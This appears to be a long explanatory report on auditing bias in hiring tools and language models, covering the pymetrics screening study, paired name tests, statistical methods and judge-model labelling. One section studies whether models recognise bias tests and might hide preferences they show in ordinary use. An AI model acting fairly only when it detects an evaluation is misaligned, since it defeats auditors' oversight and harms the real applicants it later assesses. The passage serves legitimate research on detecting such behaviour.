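Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured how much pooling can hide. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics, which had screened all the applications, could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication but could not veto the findings.

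Pymetrics has applicants play 12 or 16 online games intended to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and Bommasani and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Positions drew about 2,400 applications each, too many for staff to read, so the researchers treated the lack of a recommendation as a rejection.

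In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.90, well above the threshold. The paper reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, averaged across positions, which is also above the threshold.

Pymetrics's own researchers had reached a similar result in an earlier analysis of 60 jobs and about 400,000 candidates, with an average ratio of 0.93 for Black compared with white candidates. But the ratios for individual jobs typically differed from that average by about 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, roughly one job in ten would have fallen below 0.8.

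Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact at about that frequency when they analyzed each position separately. They tested a position for a group only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, so the percentages below cover only those positions, not all 1,746.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
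| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The corrected figures are the safer guide to how common the problem is. The uncorrected ones may still matter to an employer, because a regulator can investigate a single position regardless of how many others the researchers tested. Chance is unlikely to explain the main result. If the method often produced false alarms, they should have appeared for white applicants as well, but after correction it flagged only 4 positions for adverse impact against them. Sex made little difference by comparison, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

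The 82 positions were popular. They received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. Among applicants, 30.7% of Black people and 18.5% of Asian people applied to at least one of the positions. The two measures are easy to confuse, and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers themselves, mistakenly gives the share of applications as a share of applicants.

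Bommasani and colleagues also calculated a shortfall, which is the number of extra recommendations a group would have received if the models had recommended it at the same rate as the most selected group. In job A, group X has a shortfall of 30. Across the affected positions, the shortfall was 11,513 recommendations for Black people and 29,320 for Asian people. That is about 29 for every 100 applications that Black people sent to those positions, and 25 for every 100 from Asian people. The total for Asian people is larger because pymetrics received many more applications from them.

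Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact found in individual positions. In business and financial jobs, the aggregate impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold, yet 14% of the positions tested showed adverse impact after correction. The aggregate ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for both Black and Asian applicants, and that category had at most ten positions to test for each group.

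The results are compatible with the earlier outside audit, in which Wilson and colleagues confirmed that pymetrics tested its models against the four-fifths rule before using them and had safeguards against deploying any that failed. They did not examine results for real applicants. The company ran its tests on a separate set of players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each racial group. The people who apply for a particular job may play the games differently from those players, so a model can pass the test and still produce a disparity in use.

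In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) raise the related concern that developers can game such tests when they use them as a target while building a model. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation on actual applicants, even if the vendor has already certified the model.

### Repeated rejection

Because the records had an identifier for each person, Bommasani and colleagues could also see what happened to people who applied more than once. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% represents about 20 people.

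The researchers compared these rates with those expected if each position had the same rejection rate but its decisions were independent of those for other positions. The observed rates were higher for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, only about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four.

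One reason is that pymetrics keeps each person's game results for 330 days and reuses them for later applications. Some employers also shared models, with 42 models used at more than one company, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's interview with the researchers (2026). However, few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most of the pattern comes from different models evaluating the same game results similarly.

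To find out whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen people through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers also limited each person to models that had screened people with overlapping applications. Under that limit, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

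Bommasani and colleagues suggest that reliance on a single vendor causes the excess of repeated rejections. They point to an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was no more common than it would be if the companies decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers deliberately made the résumés equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Some people would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different and accurate test. Without a measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, auditors cannot tell from the records how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor and how much from real differences between applicants. The racial disparities do not depend on this comparison, since adverse impact is a difference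 in selection rates, whatever its cause.

### Applicants of unknown group

Many applicants decline to give their race or sex, and some employers never ask. Leaving these people out of the calculation assumes that they would not have changed the result. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far the result could move if that assumption is wrong. They suppose that everyone of unknown group belongs to the group under examination, first with the tool rejecting all of them and then with it selecting all of them:

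lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, the highest selection rate of any group is 50%, and the group of 20 other applicants is unknown. The reported impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.90. If all 20 belong to the group and none were selected, its rate falls to 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio to 0.75. If all 20 belong to the group and all were selected, its rate rises to 65 ÷ 120, or 54.2%, and the ratio to 1.08, which means the group's rate would exceed the comparison group's. The auditor should therefore report 0.90 with a possible range from 0.75 to 1.08, and cannot say whether the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule.

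An auditor with the full records can narrow the range, because the records usually show what the tool decided about the unknown applicants. If it selected 10 of the 20, the group's selection rate must lie between 45 ÷ 110 and 55 ÷ 110, and the ratio of its rate to the comparison group's must lie between 0.82 and 1.00. This calculation holds the comparison group's rate at 50%, as Gerchick and colleagues do, but some of the unknown applicants may belong to that group. If the comparison group also had 100 known applicants, the range widens to between 0.75 and 1.10, because all 10 rejected applicants could belong to one group and all 10 selected applicants to the other. The auditor should state which calculation the report uses.

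These bounds are extremes, and the true values probably lie well inside them. A less extreme method assumes that applicants whose group is unknown are split among the groups in the same proportions as the rest. Gerchick and colleagues considered it, but earlier research on how employers collect such data suggested that the assumption would rarely hold. With their wider bounds, 70% of the ratios they could check in New York's published audits might have been below 0.8.

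In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. For every applicant recorded as Black, there were about 17 whose race was unknown. The bounding formulas would put the selection rate for Black applicants between 3% and 97%, a range too wide to be useful.

How much the missing race data weakens the study depends on why it is missing. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race. Where an employer said no, the position dropped out of the analysis, and the ratios for other positions were unaffected. Where applicants declined to answer, the ratio for that position could be too high or too low. Bommasani and colleagues expect to have understated the total harm, because they left out affected people who did not give their race and positions where too few applicants gave theirs. Their expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected, but it does not show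 that applicants who answered were typical of those who did not.

### What the records leave open

The pymetrics records show which applicants the models recommended, but not which game or trait produced the disparity or whether the models chose good employees. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) lists three kinds of evidence that the EEOC accepts from employers who have to prove that a test is related to the job: that scores predict performance (criterion validity), that the test samples the work itself (content validity), or that it measures a trait the job requires (construct validity). Bommasani and colleagues had no data on performance. They also could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not tell whether a less discriminatory version would have served the employers equally well. Adverse impact can therefore justify an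 investigation, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law. Fortune (2026) went further than the evidence when it described the affected positions as having "discriminatory outcomes".

The records also cover only pymetrics' recommendations, not what employers did with them. Some employers may have interviewed people whom pymetrics did not recommend, and all of them made further choices among those it did. The data end in 2022, the year another company bought pymetrics. Tools that read résumés or use language models may also behave differently from one that scores games.

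Finally, the study does not compare hiring with and without the tool. Stanford HAI says that such tools "increase racial bias", but the employers' previous methods might have produced smaller or larger gaps. To support that claim, an auditor would need selection rates for similar applicants from before the employer adopted the tool, or from comparable jobs filled without it.

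## Testing a language model with inputs that differ only in the person's group

The pymetrics records show a gap in recommendations but not its cause. An auditor who can query a system can check one possible cause with a paired test, which uses inputs that are identical except for a signal of the person's group, such as a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers this way with paper résumés. Language models suit the method because they answer in seconds and handle each query separately, so an auditor can send tens of thousands of applications.

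### Building the test

The auditor starts with base profiles, which are realistic applications with no name or other sign of the person's group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used 12 résumés, 12 consumer credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients. It paired each profile with each of the same 40 names, five for every combination of sex and race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian), which gave 480 applications in each field.

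Each group must get the same profiles. In a side test of two new prompt wordings, Vohra and Ravikiran used a schedule that accidentally paired Black names with weaker résumés. Those résumés averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the résumés with white names. One of the new wordings appeared to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points. When the researchers compared the groups on the same résumés, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

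The auditor can signal the person's group by stating it outright, using a name, writing in a dialect or including an earlier conversation with a user from that group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared all four methods on three models, using 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals gave clearly opposite results, one favouring Black users and the other white users. An auditor using only one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

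Some signals of a person's group are much weaker than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list of names, and about 10% of the time from dialect. A test that finds no difference between names may therefore show only that the model did not connect the names with race.

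Signals of a person's group also carry other information. A dialect changes the grammar and vocabulary of the request, which can affect the answer on their own. The model OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals that people actually give and reporting the result for each separately.

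The auditor must also choose an answer format, such as a rating, a yes-or-no decision, a ranking or a sum of money. The format should match how the owner uses the system, but a coarse format can hide a difference. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. The average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted every version in yes-or-no tests. A yes-or-no test that does not detect missing qualifications is unlikely to detect a small effect from changing a name. Sorokovikova and Eremenko (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found negligible differences between personas when models answered benchmark questions, but pronounced differences when the models gave advice on salary negotiations.

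If the model compares several people at once, the order of the list can change the result. The models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of the four, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran instead found a small advantage for the first person listed. Because the direction varies, the auditor cannot apply a standard correction. The auditor should vary the order so that every group appears equally often in each position, either on average by randomizing the order or exactly by using a balanced schedule.

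The auditor should also repeat each query, because the same query can produce different answers even when the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. Roy and colleagues sent each query 20 times in their main tests. A single pair of names can also be misleading. In their test of Indian surnames, GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Of the two surnames, only Nadar belongs to a group that India's constitution protects because of caste discrimination. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two sets of surnames overall.

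### Deciding whether a difference is real

The z-test for selection rates assumes two separate sets of applicants. For paired yes-or-no answers, McNemar's test is more suitable because it uses only the pairs in which the two answers differ. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 24,024 pairs of applications to GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with a white name, and in 443 only the one with a Black name. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. The test statistic is:

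(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If the model treated the two groups alike, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for 186.

An audit usually makes many such comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in every combination of three fields and three answer formats. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all 36 together.

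A result that is not significant can mean either that there is no bias or that the test was too weak to find it. To tell which, an auditor can add a difference of known size to the data, called a planted disparity, and check whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, where one unit is roughly one place in the ranking. It could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero.

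An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Before seeing the result, the auditor chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. The auditor then calculates a 90% confidence interval, which runs from 1.645 standard errors below the estimate to 1.645 above it. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the data rule out an effect that large in either direction.

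In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants, with a standard error of 0.023. The upper end of the interval was 0.084, just below the margin of 0.090, so the test rules out an advantage of 0.090 points but not one of 0.08. Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm as well as statistics. An advantage of 0.090 is equivalent to one extra point for about one applicant in eleven, which an employer may or may not consider small.

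### Why earlier studies disagreed

Early paired tests on language models produced contradictory results. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found that Claude 2.0 favoured women and minorities, and Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found the same for 11 models. An and colleagues (2024) found penalties for disadvantaged groups in five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and Armstrong and colleagues (2024) found them in GPT-3.5. Auditors still need to know whether this disagreement came from the models or from the tests, although the studies are otherwise mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced all of those tested.

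Results depend partly on the age of the model. Gao and colleagues gave the same test to 14 models. GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured white and male names. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and none significantly favoured white names. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and later came closer to neutrality.

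However, their panel contains only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence for a change between generations. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured minorities. A model's age also can't explain why researchers reached different conclusions about the same model. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred women when choosing among candidates but gave them lower salaries when assessing them one at a time.

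In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) proposed that whether a model appears to favour or penalise minority claimants can depend on the answer format. Lukk wrote 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, and gave them to 14 models under names that signalled race and sex. When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants on a five-point scale. When the same models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than white claimants, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings.

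Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the claimants. In transparent tests the appeals were identical except for the names, and most models gave everyone the same amount. In disguised tests the appeals also described different circumstances. The average difference between white claimants and other groups was $36 in the transparent tests and $121 in the disguised ones. The cause of the claimant's need had a much larger effect. People in need because of outside events, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused the problem.

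### Testing the format explanation in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurred in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, two with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions (whether to shortlist, approve credit or escalate to urgent care), and ranked applicants in groups of four. In the disguised rankings, the four applicants differed in quality, and each race had an equal share of strong and weak profiles and of positions in the list.

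None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. The main test, which the researchers had named in advance, was whether the difference between Black and white applicants in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They acknowledge that this interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the equivalence tests provide the stronger evidence.

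For ratings, those tests rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's in all three fields, but the data still suggest a smaller advantage in two of them. In hiring it was about half the size of Lukk's and positive in four of the five models. In lending it was 0.045 points, almost the same as in hiring. Both would have been significant if they had been the only comparisons. The effect also seems to depend on whether the models use step-by-step reasoning, which was switched off for most of them. When the researchers switched it on for two of these models, in hiring only, the advantage fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

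The first batch of hiring rankings was too small to exclude a penalty of 0.067 places. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected 3,000 more rankings and combined them with the originals, which ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 places. They reported this extension separately because they decided on it after seeing the first estimate. They did not collect more rankings for lending and triage, where the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could have gone unnoticed in either field.

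An applicant's position in the list had as much influence as any group difference. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The uncertainty in this comparison is larger than the gap between the two figures, so the data do not show that order matters more than group. However, an unbalanced list could produce an apparent group difference as large as the one the auditor is looking for.

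It remains unclear why Lukk found a reversal and Vohra and Ravikiran did not. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's appeals on their five models, both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Something in the appeals may produce the reversal. The treatment of ties may also explain the difference. Vohra and Ravikiran's instructions allowed equal ranks, whereas they describe the earlier audits as forcing an order. A model that has to rank otherwise identical applicants may use their names or their positions in the list.

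Their results have several other limits. Names were the only signal of group, and the researchers did not measure how reliably the models connected the names with race. Each field had only 12 base profiles. The prompts were minimal, with no company, job advertisement or hiring policy. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their findings as proof that any deployed system is fair.

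### Whether models recognise the test

A model trained to avoid obvious discrimination may behave well in a bias test but differently in ordinary use. Test recognition is a model's ability to tell that an input is a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran measured it by showing each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asking what the request was for.

The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When a multiple-choice question offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an answer, the models chose it for every transparent test and 70% of the disguised ones. But they also chose it for 74% of placebo rankings, in which all four names came from the same group and there was no bias to test, so offering the answer had evidently prompted them to choose it. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, the models mentioned fairness or bias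 for 89% of transparent tests, 2% of disguised tests and none of the single applications. A model's stated view of a request may also differ from what influenced its original decision.

In every transparent ranking, Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave all four applicants the same rank. Lukk's models mostly divided the money equally in the same situation, and Lukk suggests that they may have recognised the test or responded to its resemblance to bias tests in their training data. Vohra and Ravikiran's control makes this harder to establish, because their models also tied every set of applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described 89% of those rankings as fairness tests too. The applications were otherwise identical whenever the test was recognisable, so the experiment cannot distinguish a model that is hiding a preference from one that has no preference and correctly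 ranks identical applications equally.

Ties in a transparent test are weak evidence of how the model will rank real applicants, who are never identical. Single applications and disguised rankings are more informative. Placebo rankings are also worth including, because any disparity in them must come from the test itself.

### Audits that do find differences

Other audits published in 2026 found clear differences between groups. *Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tested how models judge potential marriage partners in India and found the largest differences. Caste is a hereditary ranking of families that still strongly influences marriage there. The researchers took 200 anonymised profiles from the matrimonial site Shaadi.com and varied the stated caste and income, producing 5,000 versions. Five models rated each candidate from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility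 and marital stability.

On average, the models rated matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. In GPT-5-nano, each step between the two partners' castes lowered the rating for social acceptance by about one point, while moving from the highest of five income brackets to the lowest lowered it by 0.3 to 0.5 points. All five models, including BharatGPT, which was developed for Indian languages and settings, gave lower ratings for social acceptance and cultural compatibility to Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy.

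Much of this result came from the prompt, which told the model to answer as a 25-year-old of a stated caste who "comes from a traditional family". Naik and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 5% of Indian marriages were between castes, so a model predicting that such a family would disapprove may be accurately describing real prejudice. The ratings could still do harm if a matrimonial site used them to rank people.

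Naik and colleagues reran the test on two models with an added instruction to ignore caste and refuse biased viewpoints. In Llama 4, the gap between same-caste and cross-caste ratings fell from 1.61 to 1.08 points for male evaluators and from 1.41 to 0.93 for female evaluators. In BharatGPT, the gap fell only for female evaluators. The rest of the prompt, including the traditional family, stayed the same, so the researchers accept that they cannot tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the model and how much from the viewpoint they assigned to it.

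Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a smaller but consistent difference in estimated salaries. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés for six racial and ethnic groups and gave them to five models, each acting once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. In all ten cases, the models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

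The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and the researchers had also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". To separate the two influences, they repeated the test on 300 résumés with four models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior recruiter. Male-associated descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three models acting as an ordinary recruiter and for one acting as a senior recruiter. Where detectable, the effect of name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the findings may not apply to newer ones.

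| Audit | Signal of group | Answer requested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No difference by race or sex after correction |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no | GPT-3.5 favours white and male names; most later models slightly favour Black and female names |
| Roy and colleagues | Name | Score from 0 to 100 | No difference by Indian surname group; differences between US names in one model of four |
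| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns and descriptions | Salary | Estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |
| Naik and colleagues | Stated caste | Rating from the viewpoint of someone from a traditional family | Large preference for the same caste; lower ratings for Dalits |

The strength of the signal and the kind of question asked probably explain much of the contrast. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of caste in hiring, but they signalled caste only through surnames and asked the models to score résumés against a job description. Naik and colleagues stated the caste and asked about social acceptance in matchmaking. Because the two audits differ in the signal, the task, the viewpoint and the models, it is not yet clear which difference matters most. An auditor could find out by stating caste in the hiring test or by removing the traditional family from the matchmaking test.

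The answer format may explain the salary result. A 1% or 2% difference in salary is visible in dollars but would seldom change an applicant's whole-number rating. Nghiem and colleagues also found a disadvantage for women in salaries but not in choices between candidates.

An audit also needs enough queries to each model to detect small gaps. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 favoured Black names by 1.0 percentage point, using 24,024 pairs. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested Qwen3.5, but made only 120 yes-or-no hiring decisions per race with each model, so a gap of that size would amount to about one decision. Their pooled estimate, a gap of 0.2 percentage points across five models, does not contradict Gao and colleagues' result for one of them. An employer needs enough data on the particular model it uses.

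### Estimating a disparity with few queries

Small gaps require many queries. In a paired yes-or-no test, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately:

1.96 × √(share of pairs with different answers ÷ number of pairs)

In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5's answers differed in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, 1,000 pairs give a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.5 takes about 9,000 pairs, or 18,000 queries. An outsider who pays per query, or whose access the company limits, may be unable to send that many. Reusing the same few profiles also makes the true uncertainty larger than the calculated margin.

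Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number of queries by choosing the most informative ones. Unlike a paired test, their method, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), measures whether a system is equally accurate for two groups, using real texts for which the auditor already knows the correct answer and the person's group. Accuracy here is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The disparity is the difference between the two groups' values.

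BAFA works in rounds:

1. The auditor sends the system a small sample that includes both groups, and records the scores.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to reproduce those scores closely. One has the largest disparity compatible with the scores and the other has the smallest, so the two disparities form an interval for the true one.
3. The auditor finds the texts on which the two small models disagree most, and sends those to the system next.
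4. The new scores rule out some of the possibilities, and the interval narrows. The auditor repeats the process until it is narrow enough or the budget runs out.

Hartmann and colleagues first tried BAFA on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately made less accurate for comments about marginalised groups. On average over 20 runs, BAFA came within 0.02 of the true disparity after 144 queries, while stratified sampling, which draws texts at random within each group, needed 5,956. In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini identified people's occupations from short biographies of men and women. BAFA needed 340 queries and stratified sampling 1,748. When an error of 0.05 was acceptable, the gap in this second test narrowed to 148 queries for BAFA and 212 for stratified sampling.

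The second test is closer to a real audit, but its results are weaker than they look. The true disparities were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the disparity. For the first 100 to 120 queries, BAFA was less accurate than simple sampling. The researchers also knew the true disparity and could see when the estimate was close enough, whereas an auditor would have to rely on the interval. That interval contained the true value more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs more from the small models that BAFA trains. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the interval in such cases as a working guide, not a guarantee.

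BAFA needs fewer queries but also more computing, because the auditor has to retrain the small models in every round. It is most useful when queries are expensive or limited and the auditor already has labelled data. Hartmann and colleagues expect the approach to work for other measures, such as differences in error rates, but they have tested it only on this one.

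## Measuring bias in generated text

BAFA depends on texts for which the auditor already knows the right answer, and open-ended output such as a bedtime story or career advice has no right answer. To audit such output, the auditor sends the model realistic requests, collects and labels many outputs, and compares the labels between groups. The groups may be the users who ask or the people the text describes. A label may record a judgement, such as whether the text repeats a harmful stereotype, or a plain feature, such as the main character's sex.

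### OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name, gives different answers to people with different names. This was a first-party audit by OpenAI, so the researchers could use 1.1 million real requests from subscribers. They sorted the requests into 66 tasks, such as creating a résumé or writing a story, and generated answers to the same request under different names. A judge model (a language model that labels another model's outputs) then assessed, for each pair of answers, whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype.

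The researchers did not tell the judge, GPT-4o, who had received which answer. In an earlier version they did, and it labelled almost any difference as a harmful stereotype. It often flagged the same pair of answers again after the researchers swapped the two names.

Chance also produces stereotyped pairs. One request was for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chose each meaning half the time regardless of the name, a quarter of the pairs would give a woman the teaching projects and a man the engineering ones. Another quarter would do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero when names make no difference.

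Over a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while none of the newer models exceeded 1% on any task. Rates were about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile written by the user, so an auditor who tests only profiles could underestimate the rate of stereotypes when memory is used.

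The audit covers only the first message of each conversation, in English, and it cannot detect bias that depends on how different groups write. Outsiders cannot repeat it on the same requests because those are private. They can instead use public collections of chatbot conversations, such as LMSYS and WildChat, where Eloundou and colleagues got the examples they showed to human raters.

### What each way of labelling misses

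| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Counts words from a fixed list, such as pronouns, insults or expressions of doubt | Ignores context, and misses stereotypes in ordinary words |
| Classifier | A model trained on labelled examples scores each text, for instance for toxicity | Misses bias unlike its training examples, such as polite condescension |
| Judge model | A language model answers a question about each text | Its errors vary with the instructions, the language and the group |
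| Human raters | People read and label each text | They are slow and expensive, and they disagree |

A single entry can distort a word list's results. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) applied HurtLex, a list of hateful words, to models' answers about people with mental health conditions. The list includes "can", and the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", so it flagged every answer that began "I can't assist". Even without that entry, HurtLex flagged 85% to 90% of the answers in which the models complied, because of words such as "disorder" and "political".

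Judge models can take context into account, but an auditor needs to compare their labels with people's for each group. In the OpenAI audit, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human rating (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and 0.34 for Hispanic names. In the same audit, the largest Llama model reached 0.69 for Hispanic names, so it may be worth trying several judges, although Eloundou and colleagues concluded that judges from other developers were not substantially better. These comparisons used small samples, about 50 pairs of answers for gender.

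The reliability of judges also depends on the quality and language of the text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation make judges more likely to call a text biased. Its explanation is that a judge can find bias in one surviving fragment but must understand the whole text to clear it. Models seldom make typing errors, but their users do, so the problem could arise when a judge reads the whole conversation. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges decided whether models had complied with requests for misinformation. The judges agreed with people more than 85% of the time in most languages, but noticeably less in Igbo.

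Even good agreement with people may not show that a label is right. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with two human readers almost as well as they agreed with each other, and concluded that the judge was not an important source of error. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge's helpfulness ratings correlated at only 0.42 with the average of three human ratings, and the people agreed with one another even less. When people disagree that much, the auditor should report the disagreement, because there is no consensus for a judge to match.

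### Judge errors when bias is rare

A judge that looks accurate can be wrong about most of the outputs it flags. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 outputs are biased, and that the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Biased | Not biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 180 | 490 | 670 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27%, are correct. The flags also give a bias rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. The simplest remedy is for people to check every flagged output, which means reading 670 outputs instead of 10,000. They would remove the 490 false alarms but would not find the 20 biased outputs that the judge missed.

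The auditor can also correct the overall rate without checking every flag. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 2%. The formula requires the judge's two error rates, which the auditor gets from a calibration set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge.

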